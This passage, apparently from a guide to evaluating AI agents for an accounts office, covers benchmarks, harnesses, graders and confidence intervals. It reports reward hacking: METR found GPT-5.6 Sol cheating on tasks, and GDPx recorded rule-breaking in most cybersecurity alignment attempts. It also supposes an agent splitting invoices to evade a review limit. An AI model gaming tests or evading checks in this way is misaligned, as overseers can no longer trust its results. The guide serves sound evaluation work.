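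The occupations were selected by a careful procedure, but professionals chose the tasks within them, so the tasks are not a random sample. Patwardhan and colleagues also excluded tasks that depend on unwritten knowledge, personal information, proprietary software or communication with other people. The invoice agent's job would probably be excluded because the agent has to work in the office's accounting system.

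Each occupation has at least 30 tasks in the full set and five in the published set, however many people work in it. The researchers calculated each task's dollar value by multiplying the time it takes by the median wage. This value is a sensible measure of economic output, but it can be very different from the cost of failure. If a clerk's check of new bank details costs $4 in wages, the task would be valued at $4 even when it prevents a $900 loss.

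The test is also limited because the prompt contains all the information the system needs. Patwardhan and colleagues acknowledge that people at work often have to find out what a task involves, and report that models did worse in an experiment with less context.

Two other companies have published newer results. Artificial Analysis runs GDPval's published tasks with its own harness and ranks models by Elo, a chess rating system in which the difference between two ratings predicts how often one player beats the other. Claude Opus 5.5 led its *GDPval-AA v2.1 Benchmark* in late November 2026 with 1866, followed by Muse Wonder Full with 1857 and Kimi K3.1 Pro with 1856. Each rating has a margin of error of about 26 points, so the order of the three could easily be different. The ratings compare models only with each other, with DeepSeek V4.1 Flash fixed at 1600, so a high rating doesn't show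 that a professional would accept the work.

Mercor has written additional tasks in the style of GDPval, which it doesn't publish, and reports how models do on both sets.

| Model | Score on the published tasks | Score on Mercor's extended benchmark | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.6 | 86.0% | 61.8% | 24.2 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 85.6% | 62.9% | 22.7 |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 85.2% | 57.8% | 27.4 |
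| Claude Opus 4.8 | 84.5% | 58.9% | 25.6 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 78.6% | 65.3% | 13.3 |

According to Mercor, all five models did worse on the extended benchmark, and Claude Fable 5 moved from last place to first. Developers may have trained their models on the published tasks or very similar ones, which would raise scores on those tasks. Mercor's tasks may also be harder or need different skills. The figures don't show which explanation is right. Mercor's *APEX Benchmarks* also gives both kinds of score for another benchmark, where GPT-6 Astra scored 95.8% on the original version and 85.1% on the extended one.

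Whatever the cause, somebody who chose between these models on the published tasks would have ranked Claude Fable 5 last. The office's own invoices have the advantage that no vendor could have trained on them unless the office had shared them. If the vendor asks for sample invoices to set up the agent, the evaluator should draw the test cases from the rest.

### AA-Briefcase and scattered files

Artificial Analysis released AA-Briefcase in June 2026. Its main new difficulty is finding the relevant information. A GDPval task may come with a few reference files, and no published task has more than 17. An AA-Briefcase task comes with hundreds, many of which are irrelevant or contradict each other. Artificial Analysis' *Announcing AA-Briefcase* (2026) describes four invented projects, each lasting several weeks, with 91 tasks in all. The files include more than 3,500 emails and 25,000 Slack messages.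 Experts in data science, product management and corporate strategy developed the tasks over several months, and Artificial Analysis keeps them all private.

Each task has a list of checks that the work either passes or fails, such as whether the system used the right evidence or noticed a requirement buried in an email. Graders also compare the work with another model's on analytical quality and on presentation. The three results go into one Elo rating.

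At launch, Claude Fable 5 had the highest rating, but it passed every check on only about three of the 91 tasks (3%). On 31 tasks, no model passed more than half of the checks. A report that fails one check in twenty may need little correction, but someone who wants to use the work without reading it needs to know how often a model passes every check.

Artificial Analysis also measured how much searching for information matters. For each check, it worked out the fewest files a model would have to read to pass. The best group of models passed about 55% of the checks that needed only the prompt, and about 40% of those that needed five or more files. Checks that need more files could be harder in other ways too, but the pattern is what one would expect if tests that supply all the information make AI systems look better than they would in an ordinary office.

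Artificial Analysis has since updated the benchmark. As of early December 2026, Claude Sonnet 5.5 leads the *AA-Briefcase v1.1* leaderboard with a rating of 1811, ahead of Claude Opus 5.5 with 1796. Both are well above Claude Fable 5.1, which has 1669. A higher rating doesn't show how many tasks a model now completes without a fault, since better presentation can raise it. The order also differs from GDPval's. Kimi K3.1 Pro, practically level with the leader on GDPval's published tasks, is twelfth on the AA-Briefcase leaderboard, which lists each setting of a model separately.

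AA-Briefcase doesn't test how a model's early mistakes affect its later work, which is an important part of a long project. Each task builds on earlier weeks, but the model starts each one without its own previous work. In deployment, an invoice agent might match a supplier to the wrong account in January and then rely on that record until June.

Another test of agents, Agents' Last Exam from Berkeley, appeared in the same month. Franzen (2026) reported in *Surprise upset* that GPT-5.5 had beaten Claude Fable 5 on it. When AA-Briefcase launched, Claude Fable 5 ranked first on it and GPT-5.5 fourth. Both tests were meant to be demanding, but a buyer who relied on only one could have chosen either model, depending on the test. To choose between the tests, the buyer would have to check which one contains work like their own.

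### GDPx and the return of the average

The research firm SemiAnalysis released GDPx on 2 November 2026 and intends it to replace GDPval. GDPx sets longer assignments in simulated workplaces, usually with an eight-hour limit. Where possible, each model runs in its developer's agent software, such as Claude Code for Claude Opus 5.5 and Codex for GPT-6 Astra, so GDPx tests something closer to the product a customer would use.

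Under30CEO describes one finance assignment about an invented private equity deal, in which a fund buys about 62% of a snack company for $880 million. The agent has to find the facts it needs among roughly 2,000 files. SemiAnalysis criticises GDPval for supplying such facts in the prompt.

The 11 fields of GDPx include chip design, biology, software, law and finance, along with tests of alignment, meaning here whether models follow the rules they were given. SemiAnalysis left out government, real estate and insurance because it expects AI companies to earn their first large revenues elsewhere. GDPval instead started its sampling from sectors' shares of GDP. Neither method gives much weight to the routine work of a small accounts office. According to Tamindir's *En İyi Yapay Zeka Ajanı Yeni Testte Yüzde 12'yi Geçemedi*, the tasks came from 14 start-ups that sell training data to AI companies,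 so the test makers again have a stake in which weaknesses the test reveals.

Claude Opus 5.5 came first with 12%, Gemini 4 Carbon second with 10.9% and GPT-6 Astra third with 9.6%. menow.fr's *Claude, Gemini, ChatGPT* notes that some fields use pass-or-fail grading and others a continuous scale, and that the overall score is the mean of all 11 fields, weighted equally and averaged over three attempts. The 12% therefore combines completed tasks and partial marks, though press reports often describe it as the share of tasks that the model completed.

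SemiAnalysis chose specific, realistic work but then averaged the results, so its average has the weaknesses of any overall score. Tamindir reports that safety filters, which block a model from helping with requests that look dangerous, lowered the results of Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra in cybersecurity, biology and alignment. GPT-6 Astra comes first when those three fields are excluded.

The overall scores give a minimum size for this effect. Claude Opus 5.5 averaged 12% over 11 equally weighted fields and GPT-6 Astra averaged 9.6%, so their totals were 132 and 105.6 points, a gap of 26.4. To overtake Claude Opus 5.5 on the other eight fields, GPT-6 Astra must have been more than 26.4 points behind on the three that were dropped. That is an average of more than 8.8 points per field, compared with 2.4 across all 11. A few fields in which many models score close to zero can therefore easily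 decide which model comes first.

Whether to leave those fields out depends on what the reader wants to know, so no single set of weights gives every reader the right ranking. A security company that buys the filtered model has to work with the filters, so the low score fairly describes the product. For someone who wants to know what the underlying model could do without filters, the score is an underestimate. For a law firm, the three fields are mostly irrelevant.

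Results for separate fields are more informative. Under30CEO lists Claude Opus 5.5 as the leader in trading, chip design and hardware; Gemini 4 Carbon in biology and software engineering; and GPT-6 Astra in materials science and in tests of models that improve themselves. The reader still has to know why a model did well. Tamindir reports that SemiAnalysis attributes Gemini 4 Carbon's lead in biology to looser safety filters, so Gemini may not be the most knowledgeable model in that field.

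The average also combines how well a model does a task with whether it follows the task's rules. In the alignment tests, models broke at least one of those rules in 196 of 200 cybersecurity attempts. An accounts office agent that ignored the $1,000 limit would fail, however well it matched invoices.

In law, every model scored zero. In finance, only Gemini 4 Carbon scored above zero, so the overall winner also scored zero in the field that sounds most relevant to the finance manager. That doesn't make Gemini 4 Carbon the right choice for her, because analysing the purchase of a snack company has little in common with checking whether a supplier has billed twice for the same printer paper. A model could fail at the first task and be very good at the second.

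## Running the system and grading its work

Once the evaluator has chosen the test invoices, the agent has to process them under the conditions it would face in the office. A vendor demonstration is a poor substitute because it may use a newer model than the one in the contract, or a harness the office isn't buying.

### One model, two scores

ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports two scores for GPT-6 Astra on the same benchmark, 62.7% and 99.9%. ARC-AGI-3 is a set of puzzle games without instructions. The player must work out the rules and goal by trial and error, and the score depends on how many actions the player needs compared with people.

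The two scores come from two harnesses, which differ mainly in what earlier information the model can use. The Standard harness is the same for every company's models and carries forward only the notes the model writes. The Provider Adapter harness uses features that OpenAI designed for its own models. It keeps the model's hidden reasoning from one request to the next and condenses older parts of a long conversation, a step OpenAI calls compaction.

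The two headline scores also came from runs with different reasoning effort settings, which control how much the model thinks before it acts. ARC Prize's full results allow a fairer comparison.

| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness |
|---|---|---|
| Max | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
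| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

The Provider Adapter harness was at least 35 points ahead at every level and cost less each time. ARC Prize uses a single run for each result, so the small differences within the right-hand column mean little, but the gap between the columns is far too large and regular to be due to chance.

OpenAI complained about the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark's harness in July 2026. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports that GPT-5.6 Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3% when it could keep its reasoning and use compaction, as it can in OpenAI's own products. According to The Decoder, ARC Prize replied that a standard setup without any provider's special settings keeps comparisons fair.

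Both positions make sense because they concern different uses of the score. Someone comparing models from several companies wants the same conditions for all of them. The finance manager wants conditions that match her office, so she should test the agent in the harness she would buy. Comparing a score from one harness with a score from the other can mislead readers. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* describes how press reports compared GPT-6 Astra's 99.9% with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%, which came from the Standard harness. TNW had made the same comparison in its own coverage.

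### Whether to blame the model or the harness

Results for one model can't show whether a harness that suits it would suit others. *When Agents Fail* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) combined four models with four harnesses and ran them on up to six benchmarks, with four attempts at every task. It analysed 52,168 runs, including those from a few fixed pairs of model and harness.

Changing the harness could reverse the models' ranking. On 45 coding tasks, DeepSeek V4 Flash Preview beat MiniMax M3 36.1% to 30.6% in Codex CLI, but MiniMax M3 won 62.8% to 32.2% in OpenCode.

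OpenCode was the best harness on average across models and benchmarks but, as is usual with averages, it wasn't the best on every benchmark. On LOCA-Bench, which tests planning over long contexts, all four models did best in Codex CLI. MiniMax M3 scored 87.0% in Codex CLI and 21.0% in OpenCode.

Zhang and colleagues also recorded whether each run finished cleanly, meaning that it ended normally and left output the grader could read. Clean finishes were a poor sign of success. On ClawMark, a benchmark of office-like work spread over several days, Kimi K2.7 finished cleanly every time in Codex CLI but scored only 12.0 out of 100. In OpenCode it finished cleanly in 88% of runs and scored 70.4. A vendor's promise that its agent never crashes is therefore weak evidence that the agent does its work correctly.

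In such cases neither the model nor the harness is solely at fault, since the model did well in another harness and the harness did well with another model. The study compares whole harnesses, so it usually can't show which feature made the difference. It also tested GPT-5.5 in only one harness, so it doesn't show how much a different harness would affect the strongest models. The method is still useful to the office because, if the agent fails, the vendor can run the same invoices with another model in the same harness, then with the original model in another harness, and see which change helps.

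### A safe copy of the office

Before the first run, the evaluator records the model and harness versions, the prompts, the reasoning effort, and any time or cost limits, and then keeps them fixed. The computers that run the test may also affect coding results, so Center for AI Safety's *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro* documents its infrastructure.

The agent then works in a copy of the accounting system, with payments going to a dummy bank. It has the same permissions it would have in deployment, since with fewer it might look safe only because it had no chance to do harm, and with more it might fail because of something it could never do in deployment.

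The copy has to show the records as they stood when each invoice arrived. If the payment history runs to the end of the year, the agent can look up what the clerks did with the invoice it is supposed to judge. The evaluator also has to restore the copy between attempts. Otherwise the payment from the first attempt would still be on record, and the agent would rightly refuse the invoice as a duplicate.

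Restoring the copy after every invoice hides mistakes that build up over time, such as a wrong match that the agent later relies on. The evaluator can look for these by also running one month of invoices in order without restoring the copy between them.

Each invoice should go through the agent several times, because a single success may be luck. Zhang and colleagues found that MiniMax M3 in OpenCode solved 82.2% of the 45 coding tasks at least once in four attempts, but only 62.8% of its attempts succeeded. The higher figure would matter to a developer who can try four solutions and keep the one that works. The office releases a payment only once, so it needs to know the share of attempts that succeed.

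Complete records let someone check the grades afterwards. In *How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents*, Dong, Ma and colleagues (2026) had two language models review runs that benchmarks had marked as failures. The models found 14 and 10 grading errors when they had screenshots, but only 8 and 6 without them. Removing the screenshots led one model to change 12 verdicts and the other to change 13. For the invoice agent, the record should include every document it opened, every tool it used and what came back, and the state of the accounting system at the end.

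The record should also include the cost of every run, even failed ones. In Zhang and colleagues' coding tests, the most expensive 5% of runs for one combination of model and harness used about 83% of its tokens, the units of text by which providers usually charge. If the office checked its limit of $1 per invoice against the cost of a typical run, it could end up spending more than it expected.

### Four kinds of grader

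A programmed check suits work with a definite end state. After each run, a short program can compare the supplier, the amount and the purchase order with the stored answer and confirm that only one payment went out. It always grades the same result the same way, but it misses any fault that nobody wrote a check for. It may also reject an invoice that the agent correctly split between two purchase orders.

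An itemised rubric breaks a judgement into small questions that a person or a model can answer separately. For the agent's notes to the clerk, the questions might be whether the note names the right fault, gives the relevant figures and avoids accusing the supplier of anything the records don't support. The separate answers show what needs fixing. A note can still satisfy every item and be useless to the clerk if the rubric leaves out something the clerk needs.

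Experts who compare two pieces of work blind, as GDPval's graders did, can notice qualities that nobody thought to list. But their verdicts are relative, so if the agent's notes beat a clerk's in half of the comparisons, both may be excellent or both may be terrible. Experts can also prefer a polished report and miss a wrong figure in it, unless they have time to check its sources.

A language model acting as judge can read far more notes than an expert could. *Screening LLM Judges Without Ground Truth* lists several known faults of such judges, including that the order of two answers can sway them and that they tend to favour their own writing.

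The same 2026 paper cites two small judges whose grades hardly changed from run to run but matched those of human raters only weakly.

Judges can also mistake a convincing account for finished work. *OmniStepBench* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested 42 models on 233 tasks and scored each task with programmed checks, a model judge or both. Simple rules then flagged suspicious passes and partial credits, and a second model compared these with the record of the run and cancelled 143 scores. In 86 of these cases the agent had become stuck in a loop, and in 20 the judge had apparently accepted text that only looked like a tool call. The second model saw only the flagged results, so there may have been more undeserved scores.

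The office can also combine these methods. A program would check the payments, and a model judge with a rubric would grade the notes, provided its grades agree with an experienced clerk's.

### Measuring agreement

Raw agreement is the share of cases in which two graders give the same verdict. *Beyond Case Law* (2026) compares a model judge with human raters on GPT-4o's answers to legal questions.

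| | Human: correct | Human: incorrect | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge: correct | 61.2% | 0.9% | 62.1% |
| Judge: incorrect | 10.8% | 27.1% | 37.9% |
| Total | 72.0% | 28.0% | 100% |

The judge and the humans agreed on 61.2% + 27.1% = 88.3% of the answers. But two graders who often say "correct" will agree fairly often even if neither reads the answers. Cohen's kappa allows for this:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

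Given their totals, both graders would mark "correct" by chance in 0.621 × 0.720 = 44.7% of cases and "incorrect" in 0.379 × 0.280 = 10.6%, for an expected chance agreement of 55.3%. Kappa is therefore (0.883 − 0.553) / (1 − 0.553), or about 0.74. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance.

Correcting for chance agreement matters most when errors are rare. If 10 of 1,000 payments are wrong and a judge approves all 1,000, its raw agreement with a perfect grader is 99%. Chance agreement is also 99%, so kappa is 0.

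How closely model judges agree with humans varies widely across published studies. In *SkillForgeBench* (2026), a judge agreed with human verdicts on 96% of 941 decisions, with a kappa of about 0.90. *LexRubric* (2026) reports 79.4% agreement and a kappa of 0.589 between a judge and three legal experts. *Unjamming Deferrals* (2026) found a kappa of only 0.144 on whether a student policy assistant's answers were correct. Evaluators therefore have to measure agreement on their own task rather than rely on a figure from another field.

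A single agreement figure for the whole test can also hide low agreement on some requirements. *Using LLM-as-a-Judge/Jury to Advance Scalable, Clinically-Validated Safety Evaluations of Model Responses* (2026) compared three judges with a human consensus on seven criteria, and kappa ranged from 0.34 to 1.00 depending on the judge and the criterion. The office should calculate agreement separately for each requirement it asks a judge to grade.

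Kappa treats both kinds of disagreement alike, but they would affect the office differently. A strict judge would waste some of the clerk's time, while a generous one could let a bad agent through. The judge in *Beyond Case Law* was strict, rejecting 15% of the answers that humans accepted and accepting only about 3% of those they rejected. Other judges are too generous. *Agent-ValueBench* (2026) found 91.8% exact agreement between the judge and experts over 1,080 rubric items, and in the most common disagreement, the judge gave full marks where the experts gave half.

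The humans may also disagree with each other. *LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare* (2026) reviews 13 studies in which judges agreed with experts in 66% to 96% of cases. In one study, a judge matched at least one expert 83% of the time but the majority only 51% of the time. The office should find out how often the second clerk disagrees with the head clerk before blaming a judge for doing so.

### Good work through the same grader

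The evaluator can also test a grader on work of known quality. METR did this by mixing the agents' changes with code that the maintainers' projects had already accepted.

The office's limit on wrong payments makes this check essential. Suppose the grader wrongly rejects 2% of good payments. An agent that made no mistakes on 400 payments would then appear to have made eight, which is twice the limit of 1%. The evaluator can measure this error rate beforehand by running the grader on a few hundred past payments that everyone agrees were right. The evaluator also needs to test the grader on some payments known to be wrong, to check that it doesn't approve everything. During the trial, a clerk can look at every payment the grader rejects, since there should be few of them.

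The clerks should also process the test invoices, without seeing the earlier decisions, and the same grader should score their work. Their recorded error rate leaves out mistakes that nobody noticed, so comparing the agent's graded errors with that rate would be biased against the agent.

Even a carefully measured human baseline needs an explanation of how it was calculated. For ARC-AGI-3, ARC Prize tested about 500 members of the public and set each level's baseline at the median number of actions taken by only the people who completed it. OpenAI, which has an interest in the comparison, estimates from the game logs that the average tester scored 48% on the public games. An AI system that matches the baseline is therefore doing much better than the average person who plays.

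### Audits of tasks and graders

SWE-bench Pro is a coding benchmark with 731 public tasks. The best models' pass rate on these tasks rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. OpenAI had recommended the benchmark as a replacement for SWE-bench Verified in *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities*. It withdrew the recommendation in July 2026 after an audit described in *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*.

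An automated filter flagged 286 tasks as possibly broken. AI agents then investigated each one, and a researcher made the final decision. Separately, five software engineers reviewed each flagged task. The researcher judged 200 tasks broken (27.4% of the benchmark) and the engineers judged 249 broken (34.1%), so OpenAI estimates that about 30% of the benchmark's tasks are broken.

OpenAI sorts the faults into four types. Some tests require details that the task doesn't specify, so they reject working code. Some task descriptions leave out requirements that the tests enforce. Other tests check too little, so incomplete code passes. Finally, some descriptions point towards the wrong behaviour. Some of these faults lower scores and others raise them, so adding a fixed number of points can't correct a score.

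The published figures show that models passed many of the broken tasks. A model with a pass rate of 80.3% passed about 587 tasks. If 200 tasks are broken, only 531 are sound, so the model passed at least 56 broken ones. By the engineers' count of broken tasks, it passed at least 105. Some of these passes could be due to tests that check too little, or to models having seen the original solutions in training. Either way, part of the score measures something other than the ability to do the task as described.

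OpenAI sells some of the models that the benchmark measures, and the two reviews covered only the tasks that its filter had flagged. Using outside engineers makes the result more convincing, but the unflagged tasks may contain faults too.

Dong and colleagues audited agents that operate websites and desktop programs. They sorted 150 runs that five benchmarks had marked as failures into real failures, grader errors (the agent had done the task but the grader rejected it), broken tasks (for instance, the website the task needs no longer works) and unclear cases.

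| Benchmark | Recorded failures | Grader errors | Broken tasks | Unclear | Wrong verdicts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OSWorld | 57 | 8 | 2 | 0 | 17.5% |
| WebArena | 23 | 5 | 0 | 0 | 21.7% |
| VisualWebArena | 23 | 3 | 0 | 2 | 13.0% |
| WorkArena | 24 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0% |
| AssistantBench | 23 | 0 | 5 | 2 | 21.7% |
| All | 150 | 16 | 7 | 5 | 15.3% |

Of the recorded failures, 10.7% were grader errors and 4.7% came from broken tasks. The 95% confidence interval for the two combined runs from 10.4% to 22.0%, and the samples for individual benchmarks are too small to rank them. To fix these faults, WebArena's grader needs to accept more forms of a right answer, and AssistantBench needs tasks that don't depend on websites that change.

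Deciding that a verdict was wrong also takes judgement. Two language models labelled all 150 runs, and two groups of people labelled 104 of them, including every run on which the models disagreed. On those 104, the share of verdicts considered wrong ranged from 7.7% to 20.2%, depending on the rater. Dong and colleagues didn't examine any runs that the benchmarks had marked as successes, so their audit can't show whether the scores were too low overall.

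In 36 of the 122 real failures in the audit, the agent kept repeating an action that had no effect. One agent clicked the same button 27 times while the screen stayed the same. A score of zero doesn't show this repetition, but an evaluator who reads the record will see it, and the vendor may be able to fix it.

### Counting broken rules

A system can also pass a test by breaking its rules. METR (2026) encountered this problem in June when it measured GPT-5.6 Sol's time horizon at a 50% success rate. METR counts a model as cheating when it exploits faults in the test environment or uses a strategy that the task forbids. It detected cheating more often in GPT-5.6 Sol than in any other public model it had tested in the same harness.

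| How METR treats the cheating attempts | Time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| As failures, its usual method | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leaves them out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As successes | More than 270 hours | Not given |

The estimates come from the same runs but differ more than twentyfold. METR doesn't consider any of them a robust measure of the model's capabilities.

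Counting attempts that broke the rules as failures shows what the model achieves within the rules, but may understate its ability, because it might have completed some of those tasks honestly. Counting them as successes credits the model with work it didn't do as asked. Excluding them left METR with no data for several of the long tasks that would have been most informative.

An evaluator who chooses between these methods after seeing the results can change the conclusion. Before the run, the evaluator should therefore list in the specification the prohibited ways of completing the task and how a breach will count. The agent should receive these rules in the same words the office will use later, because METR believes the wording of prompts and tasks can influence how often models cheat.

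The invoice specification has a gap of this kind. Under it, every sum of $1,000 or more must go to a clerk, but the agent isn't forbidden from splitting a $1,400 invoice into two payments of $700. The right supplier would get the right amount, so a program that checked only the totals would approve the payments. The office can add that the agent must not split an invoice to stay under the limit, and that any such payment counts as wrong even if the total is correct.

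Nobody will think of every prohibited method in advance. If the agent uses one that the specification doesn't mention, the evaluator can report the result with the run counted as a success and as a failure, add the missing rule, and run the agent again on new invoices. Someone has to read the records of some successful runs as well as the failures to notice such cases.

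## From test results to a deployment decision

Suppose the office tests the agent on 60 invoices, drawn at random from a normal month, and it matches 57 of them to the right purchase order. That is 95%, exactly what the specification requires. But the manager is deciding whether to use the agent on invoices she hasn't tested, and a different sample of 60 might have given 54 or 59 correct matches.

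### What 57 out of 60 establishes

A confidence interval is a range of true rates that fit a test result reasonably well. If many evaluators ran the same kind of test and each calculated a 95% interval, about 95% of the intervals would contain the true rate. For a success rate, the Wilson interval works well even in small tests:

( p + z²/2n ± z√( p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n² ) ) / ( 1 + z²/n )

Here p is the observed success rate, n is the number of independent cases, and z is 1.96 for a 95% interval. With p = 0.95 and n = 60, the interval runs from 86.3% to 98.3%. The agent may be matching about one invoice in seven incorrectly, or fewer than one in fifty. A simpler formula, p ± z√(p(1 − p)/n), gives 89.5% to 100.5%, which includes impossible rates above 100%.

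The test therefore doesn't show whether the agent meets the 95% requirement. Showing that it does would require the lower end of the interval to be above 95%, but even 60 correct matches out of 60 would put it at only 94.0%. The test would need more invoices the closer the agent's accuracy was to the requirement. About 115 would be enough if the agent got 99% of them right, but it would take about 460 if the agent got 97% right.

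### No wrong payments in 300

The office's other main limit is on wrong payments, which must stay below 1% of invoices. Suppose the agent makes none in the test. If its true error rate is p, the chance of seeing no errors in n independent cases is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this chance to 5% and solving for p gives an upper 95% bound of

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n), or about 3/n

If a test of 60 invoices produces no wrong payments, the true rate of wrong payments could still be 5%. To support a limit of 1%, the manager needs about 300 invoices with no wrong payments, or about 475 with one.

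Requiring 300 cases without an error can also reject good agents. An agent that releases a wrong payment on 0.5% of invoices is well within the 1% limit, but it has only a 22% chance of processing 300 invoices without a wrong payment. With 2,000 invoices, the manager could accept up to 12 wrong payments and still have an upper bound below 1%. The same agent would then pass about four times out of five.

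The 3/n rule applies to a random draw from the whole workload or from one group within it. The earlier test of 400 invoices sampled each group separately, and the agent made no mistakes on 140 ordinary invoices. With handwritten invoices sent to the clerks, the estimated total was 15 wrong payments a month, within the limit of 20 for all invoices. But with no mistakes in 140 cases, the error rate on ordinary invoices could still be as high as about 2.1%, which would mean 32 wrong payments a month on 1,500 ordinary invoices.

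### Invoices that fail together

These formulas assume that each invoice is independent evidence. Invoices from one supplier usually share a layout, so an agent that mistakes the delivery date for the order number on one of them will probably do it on the next. The design effect measures how much information a test loses in this way:

design effect = 1 + (m − 1)ρ

The number of cases from each supplier is m, and ρ is the correlation between their results. When ρ is 0, results for two invoices from the same supplier are no more alike than results for any other two, and when ρ is 1, the system succeeds on all of a supplier's invoices or fails on all of them. Dividing the total number of cases by the design effect gives the equivalent number of independent cases.

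Suppose the 300 clean invoices come from 20 suppliers, 15 from each, and ρ is 0.3. The design effect is 1 + 14 × 0.3 = 5.2, so the 300 invoices are equivalent to about 58 independent ones, and the upper bound on wrong payments rises from 1% to about 5%. If each invoice came from a different supplier, all 300 would count as independent and the bound would stay at 1%.

A test without errors can't show how strongly errors cluster. The manager has to estimate ρ from other data, such as past mistakes by the clerks or by an earlier version of the agent. If she has no such data, it's safer to draw from as many suppliers as possible.

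### Success on average and success every time

If an agent succeeds with probability p on each run, and runs are independent, its chance of succeeding k times in a row is pᵏ. An agent with a 90% chance of success per run has a 0.9⁴, or about 66%, chance of succeeding four times in a row.

Raising an agent's average success rate to the fourth power gives its chance of succeeding on four invoices drawn at random. This is usually wrong for four runs on the same invoice, because a problem such as a faint scan is present in every run. In the extreme case, the agent always succeeds on 90% of invoices and always fails on the rest, so both its average success rate and the share of invoices on which it succeeds in all four runs are 90%.

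Li, Ko and colleagues (2026), in *One Success Isn't Reliability*, measured how consistently AI agents completed 507 business tasks, such as processing refunds and updating insurance claims. They ran 18 models 20 times on each task and checked the records the agent left behind. Claude Opus 5 succeeded in 66.5% of attempts and completed 47.5% of the tasks all 20 times. If each attempt had independently had a 66.5% chance of success, it would have completed only about 0.03% of the tasks every time. Kimi K3's average success rate was nine points lower, at 57.4%, but it completed just 17.6% of the tasks every time, so comparing the averages alone would have missed most of the difference between the two.

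The repeated runs of one task form a cluster, like invoices from one supplier. Milletarì and Kundu (2026), in *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability*, derive the variance of an average score over M tasks with N runs each:

variance = (τ² + σ²/N) / M

The τ² part of the variance comes from differences between tasks, and the σ² part comes from differences between runs of the same task. The standard error is the square root of the variance. Running each task more times reduces only the σ² part, while adding tasks reduces both.

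*A Trust Layer for Agent Evaluation* (2026) provides numbers for the formula. An agent using a Sonnet model had a variance of 0.143 between tasks and 0.040 within them, over five runs of 87 tasks.

| Test | Total runs | Standard error of the average score |
|---|---|---|
| 87 tasks, once each | 87 | 4.6 points |
| 87 tasks, five times each | 435 | 4.2 points |
| 435 different tasks, once each | 435 | 2.1 points |

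The four extra runs per task made the average only slightly more precise, but they showed that the agent passed 24 tasks at least once and only 12 of those every time. A single run could not have distinguished these 12 tasks from the other 12. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (2026) criticizes many studies for reporting the result of one run, often without saying how many runs they did.

The best configuration tested by García-Carrasco and colleagues passed 74 of its 75 attempts (98.7%). Those attempts covered only 15 tasks, with five attempts at each, so they show much less about how it would perform on a new task than single attempts at 75 different tasks would have.

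Estimates of long success streaks need particular care. If an agent succeeds c times in n runs of a task, the usual estimate of its chance of succeeding k times in a row is the number of ways to choose k runs from the c successes, divided by the number of ways to choose k from all n. *AgentWorld* (2026) gives the example of eight successes in ten runs, for which the estimated chance of eight in a row is 2.2%. Nine successes would have given 20% and ten would have given 100%, so ten runs are too few to estimate the chance of eight in a row on a single task.

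The office processes each invoice once, so the number of wrong payments it can expect depends on the agent's average accuracy. Repeated runs show whether the agent fails on an invoice every time or only sometimes. If it fails only sometimes, the office could run it twice and send any disagreement to a clerk. This wouldn't help with failures that happen every time. *DMAIC-Bench* (2026), which tests agents on analyses with several stages, found that 11 of 13 agents didn't get a single task of one type right on all three attempts. The office should give work like that to a person.

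### Five possible decisions

The manager can let the agent release payments alone, have a clerk review them first, restrict the agent to some of the invoices, gather more evidence, or reject the agent. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026) recommends setting the minimum acceptable results before the test runs and reporting each measure separately instead of combining them into one score. It also recommends considering more runs where mistakes have worse consequences, which suits the office too, provided the extra runs include new invoices.

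Costs help her choose between releasing payments alone and reviewing them. Let p be the agent's rate of wrong payments per invoice, L the average loss from one, r the cost of a clerk's check, and d the share of wrong payments that the clerk catches. Without review, the expected loss per invoice is pL. With review, the office pays r and still loses (1 − d)pL on the errors the clerk misses. Review is therefore cheaper when

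p > r / (dL)

Suppose a check costs $2 and catches 80% of wrong payments. As before, each wrong payment loses $300, the agent costs $1 per invoice, and a clerk who does the whole job costs $4 and makes a wrong payment on 0.9% of invoices.

| Agent's rate of wrong payments | Agent alone | Agent with review | Clerks alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2% | $1.60 | $3.12 | $6.70 |
| 2% | $7.00 | $4.20 | $6.70 |
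| 5% | $16.00 | $6.00 | $6.70 |
| 8% | $25.00 | $7.80 | $6.70 |

The agent alone is cheapest up to a rate of about 0.8%, and the agent with review is cheapest from there to about 6%. Above that, the manager should refuse the agent. If a wrong payment costs $900, as it does with new suppliers, review becomes worthwhile at just under 0.3%.

The cheapest option must also meet the requirements. If the error rate is 5% and a clerk catches 80% of the errors, exactly 1% of invoices still have a wrong payment, which fails the requirement of fewer than 1%. An option that breaches the rule on changed bank details is also unacceptable, however much it saves.

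The manager doesn't know the true error rate, so she should compare costs at the upper end of its range. With 300 clean invoices from 300 suppliers, the rate could be as high as 1%. At that rate, each invoice would cost $4.00 without review and $3.60 with it, so skipping review would lose her at most 40 cents per invoice and could save her $2. If the 300 invoices came from only 20 suppliers, the rate could be about 5%, and skipping review could lose her $10 per invoice. Although the agent made no errors in either test, she would be wise to require review if the test covered only 20 suppliers.

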